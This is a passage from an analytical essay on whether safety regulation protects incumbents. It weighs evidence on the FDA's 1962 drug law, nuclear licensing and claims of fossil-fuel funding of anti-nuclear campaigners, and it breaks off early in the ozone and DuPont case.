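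The weak point in Peltzman's method is its assumption that doctors learn which drugs work. If a patient would have recovered anyway, an ineffective drug can look effective for years, and his method would count its steady sales as proof of its value. He did check his result against expert opinion, using the American Medical Association's evaluations, which raised doubts about 16 of 80 new chemical entities from 1960–62 (20 percent) and 9 of 94 from 1964–70 (just under 10 percent). Peltzman found this suggestive, so he estimated, on deliberately pessimistic assumptions, how much money buyers wasted on the doubtful drugs. The yearly amount fell from $17.3 million to $3.4 million, but in both periods it was roughly a third of the benefit from new drugs, and he concluded that the law had reduced waste only by reducing the number of new drugs. The proportion of new drugs that the association doubted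 had still halved, although in samples this small that could be chance.

Peltzman's main estimate also left out most new products. Before 1962 companies introduced about 300 other new drugs a year, mostly combinations of existing ingredients, and Peltzman acknowledged that the medical association had criticized combinations extensively. By 1984 the FDA had judged 1,051 of the 3,443 older products it reviewed to be ineffective. That count includes combinations and many brands of the same ingredient, so it doesn't directly contradict Peltzman's figures, but it is hard to reconcile with his view that ineffective drugs were a trivial problem.

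Peltzman's evidence on competition is weaker than his evidence on innovation. He expected makers of old drugs to cut their prices when new rivals appeared, so fewer new drugs should mean higher prices. His first estimate implied that losing 20 new drugs a year would make prices rise 2.5 percentage points a year faster, but price growth slowed after 1962. His second estimate, which compared categories of drugs, was 0.1 points a year, or a cost to consumers of about $50 million annually. However, the equation behind it explained less than 4 percent of the variation in prices.

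Peltzman concluded that the amendments had not hurt drug producers, but that it was difficult to explain them as a "crypto-cartelizing device". In his account, consumers lost, but the industry as a whole did not gain what consumers lost. A finding of capture would have suited the theory of Stigler, whom Peltzman thanked for his comments, along with Friedman.

### Comparing Britain with America, and large firms with small

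The FDA and others explained the decline differently. Its commissioner, Alexander Schmidt, said in 1974 that the number of truly important drugs had stayed about the same for 22 years. He also argued that researchers had already made many of the available discoveries, and noted that new drugs were becoming rarer in England, France and Germany too. The economist Stanley Lebergott told a Senate subcommittee that thalidomide would have made doctors and companies more cautious even "if the entire FDA staff had gone fishing".

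*Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, 1978) compares the United States with Britain to separate the effect of regulation from the effects of caution after thalidomide and a shortage of discoveries. Caution and the shortage should have affected both countries, because British doctors had also prescribed thalidomide and British companies worked with the same science. Britain introduced safety reviews in 1963 but did not require formal proof of effectiveness until 1971.

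Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, the number of new chemical entities per dollar of research spending fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. This measure compares the drugs each country's industry discovered and introduced with what it had spent on research about five years earlier. The American fall was about twice as steep, but since productivity also fell in Britain, something other than American law was probably making drug research less productive, and Peltzman had been too quick to blame the law for the whole decline.

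The statistical model assumed that without the amendments American productivity would have fallen at the British rate, about 15 percent a year. On that assumption, regulation multiplied the average cost of a new drug by 2.3. Other versions of the model gave figures as low as 1.8. Regulation accounted for more than a third of the increase in cost, so the other explanations could account for much of the rest.

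The British figures begin only in 1960, so they show little about the trend before the law. But British companies also sold drugs in America, so any harm the amendments did to their research would make the estimate too low. Later figures give the regulatory explanation some further support. Britain tightened its own rules in 1971, and between 1966–70 and 1970–74 productivity fell 58 percent there and 26 percent in the United States.

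In response to Schmidt's claim about important drugs, Grabowski and colleagues wrote that most academic lists of such drugs showed a clear decline, though experts did not agree on which drugs belonged on them. New chemical entities introduced in 1957–61 had sales equal to 20 percent of the American market, compared with 5.5 percent for those introduced in 1967–71, so new products had become less of a threat to old ones.

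None of this yet shows that the costs fell more heavily on small firms. Grabowski and Vernon (1977), in *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs*, made that argument explicitly, writing that the costs and risks of drug development after 1962 had "operated as a barrier to competition". ("Ethical" was the trade's word for prescription drugs.) Their evidence was a shift in who introduced new ones:

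| | 1957–61 | 1962–66 | 1967–71 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New chemical entities | 233 | 93 | 76 |
| Firms introducing at least one | 51 | 34 | 23 |
| Four largest firms' share of sales of new drugs | 24.0% | 25.0% | 48.7% |
| Four largest firms' share of all drug sales | 26.5% | 24.0% | 26.1% |

The fall from 51 firms to 23 is weaker evidence than it looks, because with a third as many new drugs, fewer firms would have introduced one even if the law had affected them all equally. The doubling of the largest firms' share of new-drug sales is better evidence, though a few very successful products could have caused much of it. The lead in new drugs had not yet increased the top four firms' share of the whole market, which was almost the same in 1967–71 as a decade earlier, though they may not have been the same companies.

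Grabowski and Vernon also explain how size could help a company. A company with foreign operations could test drugs abroad, sell them there while the FDA was still deciding, and bring only the promising ones to the American market. American law prohibited exporting drugs that the FDA had not approved, so a company needed a factory overseas to do this. All eight of the leading innovators of 1967–71 had plants in at least eight foreign countries. Of the 57 American discoveries introduced in Britain in 1960–62, only 6 went on sale there before they did in the United States or never reached the American market. In 1972–74, 18 of 28 did. Yandle advises looking for details like the export ban, which gave multinational companies an advantage that had little to do with whether American patients got safe drugs.

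*Regulation and Firm Size* (Thomas, 1990) provides the most direct support for the charge that the rules helped incumbents in practice. It again used British trends as a control but estimated the effects separately for firms of different sizes. Small American companies suffered "devastating reductions" in research productivity. The largest companies apparently came out ahead, because the extra sales they made with fewer competitors outweighed their loss of research productivity.

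A fixed cost can thus benefit a large firm, even though the firm has to pay it, by keeping some rivals out of the market. This also helps to explain why Peltzman did not find a cartel, since the industry's overall position could have stayed much the same if large firms gained what small ones lost. Thomas's result doesn't establish capture, because it concerns what happened to firms and not what they did to get the law. But the critics have the stronger case that the 1962 rules favoured large companies over small ones in the first decades after they took effect.

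### Faster reviews for the first drug

Drug approval can also protect the first companies to enter a market, whatever their size. Carpenter, Moffitt and colleagues (2010), in *Early Entrant Protection in Approval Regulation*, examined 1,080 new drugs that companies submitted to the FDA between 1950 and 2006 and that the agency later approved. The FDA took less time to approve the first drugs for a disease than later ones. A drug one standard deviation later in the order of entry, on a logarithmic scale, waited about 3.6 months longer. The pattern grew stronger after 1962.

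An incumbent that had captured its regulator would want later drugs to be reviewed more slowly, but Carpenter and his co-authors offer another explanation, which they call "consumer co-optation". When a disease has no treatment, patients press the FDA to approve one. Once a treatment exists, the pressure eases, and the agency can take longer to review the next drug, even if it is better. The pattern should depend on differences between companies if their influence caused it, and on differences between diseases if patient pressure did. The data favoured the explanation based on patient pressure.

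The sample contains only drugs the FDA eventually approved, so it can't show whether the agency rejected later entrants more often. Even so, drug review is a good example of regulation that protects incumbents although nobody has captured the agency, because the second company still loses those months.

### Generic drugs after 1984

The 1962 law also made it harder to sell copies of drugs. Once the patent on a newer drug ran out, a rival generally had to prove again that the ingredient was safe and effective. In 1984 the Hatch-Waxman Act let generic companies rely on the original maker's trials if they showed that their copy delivered the same ingredient to the body in the same way. *Most Favored Entry Clauses in Drug Patent Litigation Settlements* (2024) describes the act as a balance, since it made generic approval cheaper and also gave the makers of new drugs ways to extend their protection.

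Part of that protection is "regulatory exclusivity", a period in which the FDA shields an approved drug from competing applications (Congressional Research Service, *Regulatory Exclusivity Reform in the 115th Congress*, 2017). Congress openly wrote this barrier to entry into the law as a reward for research, so explaining it doesn't require a theory of hidden motives.

Generics rose from about a fifth of American prescriptions in 1984 to about nine in ten today. Kefauver had wanted competitors to get access to a drug after three years. They now wait much longer, but they usually take most of the market once they enter it. Congress achieved this without lowering the standard of proof for new drugs, so the barrier to copies was never necessary to the safety rule.

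Some of that barrier lasted well beyond 1984. In 2017 Congress renewed the fees that pay for generic reviews, and regulators made approval easier. *Peltzman Revisited*, an economic study of these changes, reports that significantly more generic makers entered the market and prices fell. It estimates that easier copying discourages some innovation but that consumers gain more than they lose. Patents are another obstacle. Durvasula and Ouellette found that the growing collections of patents around drugs had no link to better drugs or to rising research costs. They attribute the problem partly to a mismatch in timing between patents and drug approval, so the approval system contributes to it. But much of an incumbent's protection against copies now comes from intellectual property law.

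### Industry fees and review deadlines

By the 1980s the usual complaint about the FDA was that it took too long to review drugs. In 1992 Congress let the agency charge drug companies for reviews, and in return the agency agreed to deadlines. It eventually promised to decide on 90 percent of new drugs within ten months, or six months for priority drugs. The average review fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. Shorter reviews should matter most to a company with no other product to sell while it waits. The law also waives the fee for a small company's first application.

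But an agency that depends on the industry's money may become too willing to please it. In 2008 Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn published a study in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that seemed to support this worry. Among drugs approved between 1993 and 2005, 14 percent of those the FDA approved just before a deadline later had serious safety problems, compared with 3 percent of the others. These drugs either left the market or received a "black box" warning, the most severe kind the FDA puts on a label.

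The FDA could not reproduce these numbers. Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed* reported that Douglas Throckmorton, an FDA official, also objected that the agency approves the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline. Carpenter admitted leaving out four or five warnings, and said that the FDA's own records had missed many more. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives corrected figures of 15 percent for the 88 drugs approved near a deadline and 5 percent for the 226 others. Those percentages represent about 13 and 11 drugs, so a few disputed warnings could change the result substantially.

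*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2011), a follow-up by Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues that covered a longer period, reported the same link. They suggested that officials under time pressure may skimp on the last stage of a review, when they settle the warnings and the plans for managing risk. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli reanalysed the follow-up, correcting what they considered errors in its data and adding factors they thought it had wrongly omitted. The link was no longer statistically significant. Neither side was neutral, because Nardinelli had been the FDA economist who answered the original study and Carpenter was defending his own work. The claim that deadlines made drugs less safe remains unproven.

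Even a solid link would not prove that capture had weakened drug review. Patients as well as companies wanted faster approvals. Companies don't profit from having to withdraw a drug, and Carpenter and colleagues suggest that patient groups, and perhaps the companies themselves, ended up worse off than they had expected.

Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, claims that drug companies have used fees to take over the FDA's drug programme. Taxpayers Protection Alliance's *Blocking Breakthroughs* (2026) puts the taxpayers' share of the programme's funding at 35 percent, but counters that the agency has become more likely to reject applications over the past ten years. This counts against a simple version of the charge, though rejections would also rise if companies submitted weaker applications. There are also signs of leniency, or at least flexibility. According to *Analysis of US Food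 and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals*, more than one in ten new drugs approved since 1992 came through a route that accepts indirect measures, such as a laboratory result, in place of proof that patients live longer or feel better.

Two recent changes could affect newcomers. In April 2025 the FDA cut about 3,500 jobs. *Innovative strategies for early detection of cardiotoxicity* warns that the cuts could lengthen reviews and slow the detection of side effects. Longer reviews would again be hardest on companies with no other products to sell. In July 2025 the agency began publishing its rejection letters, according to Worst Pills, Best Pills News. That may help small companies learn from failures that previously only the applicant and the FDA knew about.

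### Where new drugs come from now

The 1962 law did not permanently close drug research to small companies. The Congressional Budget Office reported in 2021 that companies with less than $100 million in annual revenue had developed about a third of the new drugs approved since 2009. Companies with less than $500 million accounted for more than 70 percent of drugs in the last stage of trials. The law's requirement to prove effectiveness was in force throughout this period.

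Biotechnology and venture capital made much of this possible, so the figures don't show that the requirement had stopped being a burden. The requirement may also have become more useful to small companies, because a company nobody has heard of has the most to gain from independent proof. Peltzman had considered whether such proof would increase demand for new drugs by making doctors trust them more, but he saw no sign of this in the 1960s.

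Companies with more than $1 billion in revenue originated only about a fifth of the new drugs in late trials, but they still accounted for more than half of those approved since 2009 and an even larger share of revenue. Many small companies license their discoveries to a large company or sell themselves to one. The cost of trials is one reason, but large companies also have sales forces and factories, which would give them an advantage under any approval law. The serious damage to small firms' research in the decades after 1962 did not last. Large companies still have an advantage in bringing drugs to market, but nobody has shown how much of it is due to the FDA.

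## Nuclear licensing and the charge of fossil-fuel backing

Nuclear power plants, like new drugs, need a regulator's approval in advance. American utilities traditionally needed it twice, with a construction permit before they could build a reactor and an operating licence before they could run it. From the 1960s onward, opponents of nuclear power said that the regulator served the nuclear industry. Supporters of nuclear power said that oil, coal and gas interests backed the opponents. Those interests would be unusually well placed to gain because, unlike the dominant firm in Salop and Scheffman's model, a coal company pays none of the added cost when reactors become harder to license.

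### A regulator with two jobs

In 1954 Congress allowed private companies to develop reactors and made the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) responsible for both promoting the new industry and keeping it safe. *Controlling the Atom*, an official history by Mazuzan and Walker, says the AEC wanted to protect the public without imposing rules that would slow the industry's growth. Benson's *Splitting the Uranium Triangle* (2022) describes the electric utilities, the AEC and Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy as a "uranium triangle", an alliance in which each did favours for the others. One Californian activist denounced it as rule by a "small elite corps of nuclear experts".

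The accusation that the AEC favoured the industry was largely fair, although it did sometimes discourage projects. Utilities cancelled reactors at Bodega Bay in California and Ravenswood in New York City after AEC staff indicated that they were unlikely to approve them. Whether the AEC was captured is less clear if, as Carpenter suggests, Congress's stated purposes define the public interest. Congress had told the AEC to promote nuclear power, so favouring the industry was partly its job.

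The alliance broke up in the 1970s. Local opponents of the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland sued the AEC under a new environmental law, and in July 1971 a federal appeals court ruled for them. The AEC had to write its own environmental impact statement for each reactor instead of relying on the utility's, and to consider more than radiation. Licensing stopped for 18 months. President Nixon appointed James Schlesinger chairman that August. Schlesinger chose not to appeal, and told an industry audience not to expect the AEC to fight the industry's "political, social and commercial battles".

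According to Benson's figures, construction permits issued before the ruling took 14 months on average, those pending when the court ruled took 40, and later ones took 33. Operating licences took 21 months before the ruling and 46 if they were under review at the time. Reviews of construction permits had already begun to lengthen in the late 1960s, and reviews of operating licences kept lengthening well after the AEC had learned to write impact statements, so the ruling was not the only cause of the delays.

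In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) opened hearings on emergency cooling systems, which are supposed to stop a reactor core from melting in an accident. An alliance of sixty campaign groups took part, along with the four big reactor manufacturers, and the testimony ran to more than 20,000 pages. Activists accused the AEC of silencing its own engineers who had doubts. The hearings damaged the agency's reputation, and Congress soon abolished it. A new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), with no duty to promote the industry, took over safety in 1975. Two years later Congress abolished the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy and gave its work to committees less friendly to the industry.

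In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and the NRC paused licensing until the following February while it studied the accident. President Carter decided to appoint a chairman from outside the agency, set up an advisory committee and put the Federal Emergency Management Agency in charge of emergency planning outside plant sites. In his December 1979 statement, he still called every domestic energy source, including nuclear power, critical to freeing the country from foreign oil.

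### The coal lobby's fight against reactor subsidies

The coal industry openly opposed nuclear power from the 1950s. It had lost most of its railway and home-heating sales, and power stations were its only real growth market. Atomic Insights' *Smoking Gun Part 10* collects much of the evidence. The website belongs to Rod Adams, a former submarine engineer who manages a fund that invests in nuclear companies, but he relies here on newspaper reports from the time and academic histories.

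In 1958 the Southern Coal Producers Association asked Congress to end the civilian reactor programme, which its president, Joseph Moody, called a "dismal failure". Moody then led the National Coal Policy Conference, a lobby founded in 1959 by mining companies, railroads, the miners' union, equipment makers and some electric utilities. All of this was public, and the AEC's chairman even addressed the National Coal Association's 1963 convention in a speech titled *Conventional and nuclear fuels, competitors or partners* (Seaborg, 1963).

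From 1964 the coal lobby pressed the AEC to declare that ordinary water-cooled reactors were of "practical value". *Coal has levied blast against the MWD plant* (1966), a trade report, also records this demand. The finding would have forced utilities to apply for commercial licences, and the AEC could not waive fuel charges or provide free research for commercial plants. Every reactor ordered before 1970 was licensed as a demonstration project, which also spared the applicant an antitrust review. This angered small companies and public power cooperatives that hoped to compete in the nuclear industry, so on this point they wanted the same thing as the coal lobby. Congress ended this licensing arrangement in December 1970.

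The coal lobby also attacked the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which limited what the nuclear industry would have to pay after an accident. Its representatives argued that the insurance was far too small, since an official study had put the worst case at $7 billion, and that protection from lawsuits gave companies no reason to build safer reactors. John Saylor, a congressman from the Pennsylvania coalfields, asked why taxpayers had to insure plants that the industry insisted were safe. Walker (1992), in *Containing the Atom*, quotes a trade journal's description of the campaign as "no-holds-barred opposition", but Congress renewed the act.

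These arguments were self-interested, though some were good, and most opposed subsidies rather than safety rules. A White House memorandum of May 1971 about the breeder reactor, which produces more fuel than it consumes, gives a clearer example of the coal industry using safety as an argument. According to the Nixon Foundation (2015), coal representatives cited public safety and wanted 25 to 30 years of research before anyone relied on breeders, while the AEC wanted a programme of 10 to 12 years.

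By then the coal lobby was leaving the fight. Adams thinks it withdrew because environmentalists could make the case more persuasively. He cites a January 1970 *New York Times* article, "Coal Power Gets Assist From Youth", which reported that the industry was cheered by falling reactor orders and by conservationists' new interest in nuclear plants. The article is good evidence that the coal industry welcomed the campaigners, but it doesn't show that the industry recruited, paid or advised them. The National Coal Policy Conference dissolved in 1971, and the *Times* reported several reasons for its collapse.

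### Robert O. Anderson and Friends of the Earth

People who say that fossil-fuel companies paid for the anti-nuclear movement usually point to Robert O. Anderson, the head of the oil company Atlantic Richfield. In 1969 David Brower left the Sierra Club, a large conservation group, and founded Friends of the Earth, which became a prominent opponent of nuclear power. In *Robert O. Anderson*, published by the American Nuclear Society, Adams (2013) says Anderson gave Brower $200,000 to start Friends of the Earth. Adams argues that the oil industry knew an open attack on nuclear power would fail, so it looked for proxies. His source is a book by F. William Engdahl, who also claims Anderson's company channelled millions of dollars to groups that targeted nuclear energy. *Founded for oil money by a nuclear opponent*, from RPMA Networks, another pro-nuclear site, gives the sum as $80,000.

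Drilled, a news outlet that investigates the fossil-fuel industry, asked two historians at Maastricht University, Cyrus Mody and Odinn Melsted, to check the story. They traced it to a 1970 article in *Ramparts*, a left-wing magazine that was attacking the environmental establishment for taking big business's money. Melsted found evidence of two sums for the John Muir Institute, another organisation that Brower ran: a pledge of $10,000 to set it up, and $60,000 for Brower's salary and a conference in 1970. Neither went to Friends of the Earth. Brower denied that Anderson had given him money to start the group, although Mody says Brower himself "lazily" described it that way in later years.

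The two organisations look less separate in the archives than Drilled suggests. According to the Online Archive of California, gifts to Friends of the Earth were not tax-deductible, so a wealthy donor had a reason to give through another body, and *Ramparts* claimed that Anderson had done this. The archive's guide to Brower's papers lists the institute among the affiliates of Friends of the Earth. Money for Brower's salary presumably also left him freer to build his new group. But nobody has found a transfer from one organisation to the other, and Brower said that his seed money included a $30,000 advance from a publisher.

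The accusation is much weaker on motive. Drilled reports that Brower supported nuclear power for years, that he first objected to the Diablo Canyon plant in California because of its site, and that he attributed his later doubts to a book published in 1970. Atomic Insights says he had changed his mind before he left the Sierra Club. Almost as soon as he had Anderson's money, Brower began campaigning against an Alaskan oil pipeline in which Atlantic Richfield had a stake, and Anderson stopped giving. The group's surviving records also include files on offshore drilling and oil leases.

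Anderson's obituary in the *New York Times* said that he favoured nuclear power. Adams answers that it is easy to say so in public while working against it in private. That is possible, but it means that even Anderson's support for nuclear power can't count against the theory. Adams originally also cited as evidence a secret mission to Saudi Arabia in 1956, in which a Robert Anderson threatened the king with cheap nuclear energy. This was a different Robert Anderson, as Adams acknowledged in a correction on his own site.

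Drilled overstates one point in Anderson's defence when it says that oil generated too little electricity in the 1960s and 1970s to compete with reactors. Oil supplied about a sixth of American electricity in 1973, and the coal lobby of the 1960s treated heavy fuel oil as a serious competitor. An oilman could have had a motive to oppose nuclear power, but there is no good evidence that Anderson acted on one. The evidence on funding shows only that he gave some money to a body close to Friends of the Earth.

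Fossil-fuel companies sometimes pay environmental groups to campaign against a competitor. Between 2007 and 2012 the gas executive Aubrey McClendon gave the Sierra Club $26 million, which Drilled says was for opposing new coal-fired power stations and promoting gas as a "bridge fuel". But McClendon's target was coal, and his gifts came decades after American utilities had stopped ordering reactors. Drilled found no support for the claim that Exxon paid anti-nuclear groups in the 1980s.

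### Politicians and fossil-fuel interests after Chernobyl

Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024) offer much better evidence about politicians in *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, a preliminary conference paper presented at the National Bureau of Economic Research. They ask whether fossil-fuel interests exploited the Chernobyl disaster of April 1986 to turn governments against nuclear power.

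They first compare the yearly growth in operating reactors before and after Chernobyl in the 34 countries that have ever had a nuclear plant. On average, each country added about 0.3 fewer reactors a year afterwards. In the 15 countries that were democracies in 1985, the fall was about 0.7. The other 19 showed no clear change in the simplest analysis and a fall of about 0.3 in versions that allowed for income or existing trends. An earlier version, *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment* (Qian, 2023), reports that the slowdown in democracies was greater in those with large fossil-fuel reserves. This fits the theory that fossil-fuel companies had political influence, but a country with plenty of coal or gas also needs reactors less.

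A reactor that started up in the late 1980s was usually ordered in the 1970s, so a fall in the number of new operating reactors may reflect decisions made long before Chernobyl. Benson reports that by the 1980s American utilities were already proposing no new plants and were abandoning many unfinished ones because of high interest rates, lower forecasts of demand and construction costs far over budget. This conflicts with the economist Alex Tabarrok's claim, in Marginal Revolution's *The Unseen Fallout* (2024), that the disaster ended nuclear construction in the United States. Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power* treats the accident as one factor among several.

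The American evidence starts with votes in Congress from 1979 to 2014. The study compares each member's votes on nuclear bills with the donations that the member had received from fossil-fuel companies. Before Chernobyl, members were no less likely to vote for nuclear power when they had received more of this money, and they were less likely to vote against it. After Chernobyl, they were less likely to vote for it and more likely to vote against it when they had received more. The change was greatest on close votes and on the 37 bills that most directly affected nuclear development. Because the method compares members with themselves, it rules out the simplest objection, that the companies gave to people who had always disliked nuclear power. It can't rule out that a member became more sceptical for other reasons and then attracted the money.

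Donations by fossil-fuel companies also rose by about 40 percent relative to those by other companies in the 1986 election cycle. That estimate is marginally significant, and there was no clear increase among companies that donated. More than half of the two-year cycle was over when the reactor exploded. The price of oil had also collapsed in early 1986, which gave oil companies an urgent reason, unrelated to reactors, to seek help from Congress.

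Newspapers showed a similar pattern. The authors found that, among the three largest dailies in each state, those with more fossil-fuel advertising before the accident published more anti-nuclear articles after it. The companies did not buy noticeably more advertising after the accident. The authors suggest that editors may have been protecting their revenue, but a newspaper full of oil and coal advertisements may also have had many readers who worked in those industries.

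The British evidence is the most convincing part. Miners' unions openly sponsored some Labour members of Parliament, and the Conservative government, which had just defeated the miners' strike of 1984–85, saw nuclear power as a way to depend less on coal. After Chernobyl, the members sponsored by miners' unions each made about 1.5 more anti-nuclear speeches a year than they otherwise would have. The average member made one every four years. Members sponsored by other unions showed no such change, and those sponsored by the miners did not start talking more about hospitals or health. Only a tenth of all the anti-nuclear speeches mentioned Chernobyl, while 43 percent mentioned coal.

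The miners' allies in Parliament did use the disaster to defend coal, as one would expect. Their sponsors were workers openly trying to keep their jobs. The speeches may not have changed anything, because Parliament rarely voted on nuclear questions.

None of this is evidence about campaigners. Makarin and colleagues say in a footnote that they cannot observe gifts to environmental organisations, most of which are private. Yet when they introduce the American evidence, they write that one can find the fossil-fuel industry's "fingerprints" behind many anti-nuclear activities. Their example is Anderson's $200,000, for which they cite Engdahl. Their paper therefore repeats Engdahl's claim without adding new evidence for it.

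The authors also estimate how the slowdown affected health. Using satellite measurements of air pollution, they calculate that each additional nuclear plant saves about 816,000 years of life. They multiply 0.301 missing reactors a year by 34 countries and 38 years to get 389 missing reactors, which gives a worldwide loss of 318 million years of life, 141 million of them in the United States. They warn against taking these figures literally, since their pollution data begin in 2001 and they could not put a value on the meltdowns avoided. The calculation also applies a per-plant saving to each of the 389 reactors, although many plants have several reactors, and the authors attribute the whole slowdown to Chernobyl. Still, burning coal makes the air deadlier than running a reactor does, and even a much smaller number would be a very large loss.

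### What the longer reviews cost and what they achieved

Utilities in many countries have abandoned reactors they had already started building. Makarin and colleagues count 90 since the 1980s, 40 of them in the United States. They emphasise regulation, particularly the practice of changing requirements during construction, which can force a company to rebuild work it has just finished. They cite Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, who counted licensing, regulatory delays and such changes among the significant causes of rising costs. In 2017 two South Carolina utilities abandoned a pair of half-built reactors, and the estimated cost of a similar pair in Georgia rose from $14 billion to $23 billion before they were finished.

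*The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* (2020) helps separate the effects of politics from those of ordinary construction problems. In states with more pro-environment politics, nuclear plants cost more to build, but coal plants did not. High wages or expensive concrete would have raised the cost of both. The study treats this difference as suggestive evidence that opposition to nuclear power itself made reactors more expensive, but it does not show how much of the national cost increase came from regulation. It also notes that many leading environmentalists of the 1970s preferred coal to nuclear power, at least as a temporary fuel. The coal industry therefore had little need to pay them to take that position.

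Campaigners may have caused less delay than they or their critics believed. A 1979 study by Cohen, which Benson describes, examined objections at hearings on construction permits. Officials rejected or set aside 89 of the 103 substantive objections and accepted only four as major. Hearings with objections about preventing or containing accidents took about 11 months longer, and those with objections about environmental impact statements took about six months longer. Procedural objections made no detectable difference. Cohen concluded that the delays came mainly from the NRC staff's uncertainty about safety. Terry Lodge, an anti-nuclear lawyer from Ohio, called the activists "gnats flying around the giant's head" and said that nuclear power had collapsed under its own weight.

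State governments had more influence. Benson finds that operating licences took 9 percent longer where a state's participation in the proceedings was one standard deviation higher. In the 1970s liberal states became more likely to intervene.

The delays may have made reactors somewhat safer. Benson compared reactors' records after they opened and found that a 1 percent longer review was associated with 0.4 percent fewer reported safety incidents a month, allowing for the reactor's age, technical features and economic conditions. If that relationship holds over large differences, a 46-month review would be associated with about 27 percent fewer incidents than a 21-month one. Benson says the data cannot prove that the reviews caused the improvement. A cautious utility might both take longer over its application and run its plant better. These were also low-level incidents, so the result is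 only weak evidence about the chance of a meltdown, which is what most people feared.

A slower licensing system can also make existing plants more dangerous. Utilities that could not replace old reactors ran them for longer. Makarin and colleagues estimate that after 1986 the average age of reactors in democracies rose by almost four years relative to reactors elsewhere. Using records of past accidents, they predict a higher risk from the ageing plants, but they cannot say whether it outweighs the risk avoided by having fewer reactors.

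### Who gained

Companies that sold electricity from coal and, later, gas were the obvious winners, because every cancelled reactor left demand for them to meet. Makarin and colleagues cite research showing that when a major American nuclear plant closed in 2012, gas-fired plants in the same state filled the gap at higher cost. After the Fukushima accident in Japan in 2011, Germany closed half of its reactors and replaced them by burning more fossil fuel, at an estimated social cost of €3 billion to €8 billion a year. The charge that safety campaigns serve incumbents in effect holds up well here, although the incumbents they protected were outside the industry that the rules governed.

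Owners of existing reactors were less protected than incumbents usually are. The AEC applied its new cooling requirements to plants that already had licences, so their owners faced the same costs as newcomers. One study that Benson cites found that after protests near a nuclear plant, state regulators allowed its owner a lower rate of return. The same utilities were the main customers for new reactors and lost billions on the ones they abandoned. They benefited later, since a plant whose construction costs have been paid off is worth more if hardly anyone can build another. But nobody has shown that they sought strict licensing for that reason.

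Reactor manufacturers lost most of their American market, but their surviving designs had one advantage because the NRC's staff had spent decades learning to judge water-cooled reactors. A company with a different design had to help the NRC work out what the rules should be and pay for the staff's time.

### Fees, new designs and the recent reforms

The NRC collects most of its budget from the companies it regulates. It charges applicants by the hour, so they pay more when a review takes longer. NuScale, which had no reactor to sell while it sought approval for its small water-cooled design, said it spent more than $500 million preparing the application.

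Makarin and colleagues report that the American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, estimated the regulatory burden on the average operating plant at around $60 million a year. Only $22 million of this was NRC fees, and more than half was for "regulatory liabilities". A large plant can bear such a cost fairly easily, since a 1,000-megawatt plant running 90 percent of the time would pay about $7.60 for each megawatt-hour it sold. A hypothetical 100-megawatt plant with the same costs would pay $76, which could easily be more than the electricity was worth. The NRC therefore lowered its annual fees for small reactors in 2016.

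In 2024 Congress passed the ADVANCE Act, which required the NRC to cut its hourly fees for applicants with advanced reactor designs. The new Part 53 rule gives these applicants a route to a licence that does not assume a conventional water-cooled reactor. Both changes reduce an advantage of older designs while still requiring approval in advance. Newcomers could sometimes win approval even before these changes. In December 2023 the NRC gave the start-up Kairos Power a permit to build a small test reactor cooled by molten salt, about two years after it applied.

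President Trump went much further in May 2025 with four executive orders on nuclear power. According to SAN's *40 years after Chernobyl, the US pushes nuclear power once again*, the orders called for 300 gigawatts of new nuclear capacity by 2050 and for faster testing and licensing. One required the NRC to decide on new reactors within 18 months. As with the FDA's deadlines, this limit could help newcomers but also rush reviewers.

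These reforms have revived the old accusation that the regulator serves the industry. Lovering writes in *When Power Becomes a Liability* that Trump fired Christopher Hanson, an NRC commissioner and former chair, without cause a few weeks after the orders. She also cites a ProPublica report that a government staffer working on the nuclear rules told others to "assume the NRC is going to do whatever we tell the NRC to do". If that is accurate, the commission is losing its independence to the White House. This would count as weakening capture only if the nuclear industry had brought it about and safety had suffered, and neither is established.

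Lovering also mentions a *Bloomberg Businessweek* investigation of the Koch network, which funded attacks on the NRC as part of a wider campaign for deregulation. The network's fortune comes partly from oil refining, so some fossil-fuel money is now going to the regulator's opponents. This is evidence against the view that fossil-fuel interests naturally favor strict nuclear regulation.

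## The phase-out of ozone-depleting chemicals and DuPont

The coal industry stood to gain from strict nuclear licensing because it sold a competing fuel. In the ozone case, a few large companies made both the chemicals that governments restricted and many of the replacements. DuPont, the largest of them, resisted restrictions for more than a decade, then announced its support for them in 1986. European competitors suspected that DuPont had a new product to sell.

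General Motors' laboratories developed chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in the 1920s as safe coolants for refrigerators. Manufacturers later used them in aerosol sprays, in foam and to clean electronics. CFCs are so stable that they drift up to the stratosphere intact. Ultraviolet light breaks them apart there and releases chlorine, which turns ozone into ordinary oxygen. The chlorine survives the reaction, so one atom can destroy many molecules of ozone, the gas that shields people from the radiation that causes skin cancer and cataracts. According to NOAA (2026), the American ocean and weather agency, the damage is worst over Antarctica because winds trap very cold air there and clouds form that help the chlorine destroy ozone. Under the Montreal Protocol of September 1987, governments agreed to halve production of the main CFCs by the end of the century. In June 1990 they agreed to end it by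 2000.

### What European producers suspected

Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, report that European chemical companies distrusted DuPont's change of position and feared that the reason was a breakthrough in substitutes. If they were right, American concern about ozone would create a world market for DuPont products that few customers would otherwise have bought.

The Europeans had commercial interests of their own. The United States banned most CFC aerosols in 1978, while European governments let companies such as Britain's ICI go on supplying them. American manufacturers lost an estimated 20 percent of the world market because of the ban. Benedick (2005), the former chief American negotiator, told the Senate that the European Community was the main opponent of controls and relied largely on "self-serving" data. He also said that governments in Europe, Japan and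 the Soviet Union had insisted that alternatives did not exist, cost too much or would not work, a position that is hard to reconcile with the belief that DuPont already had them.

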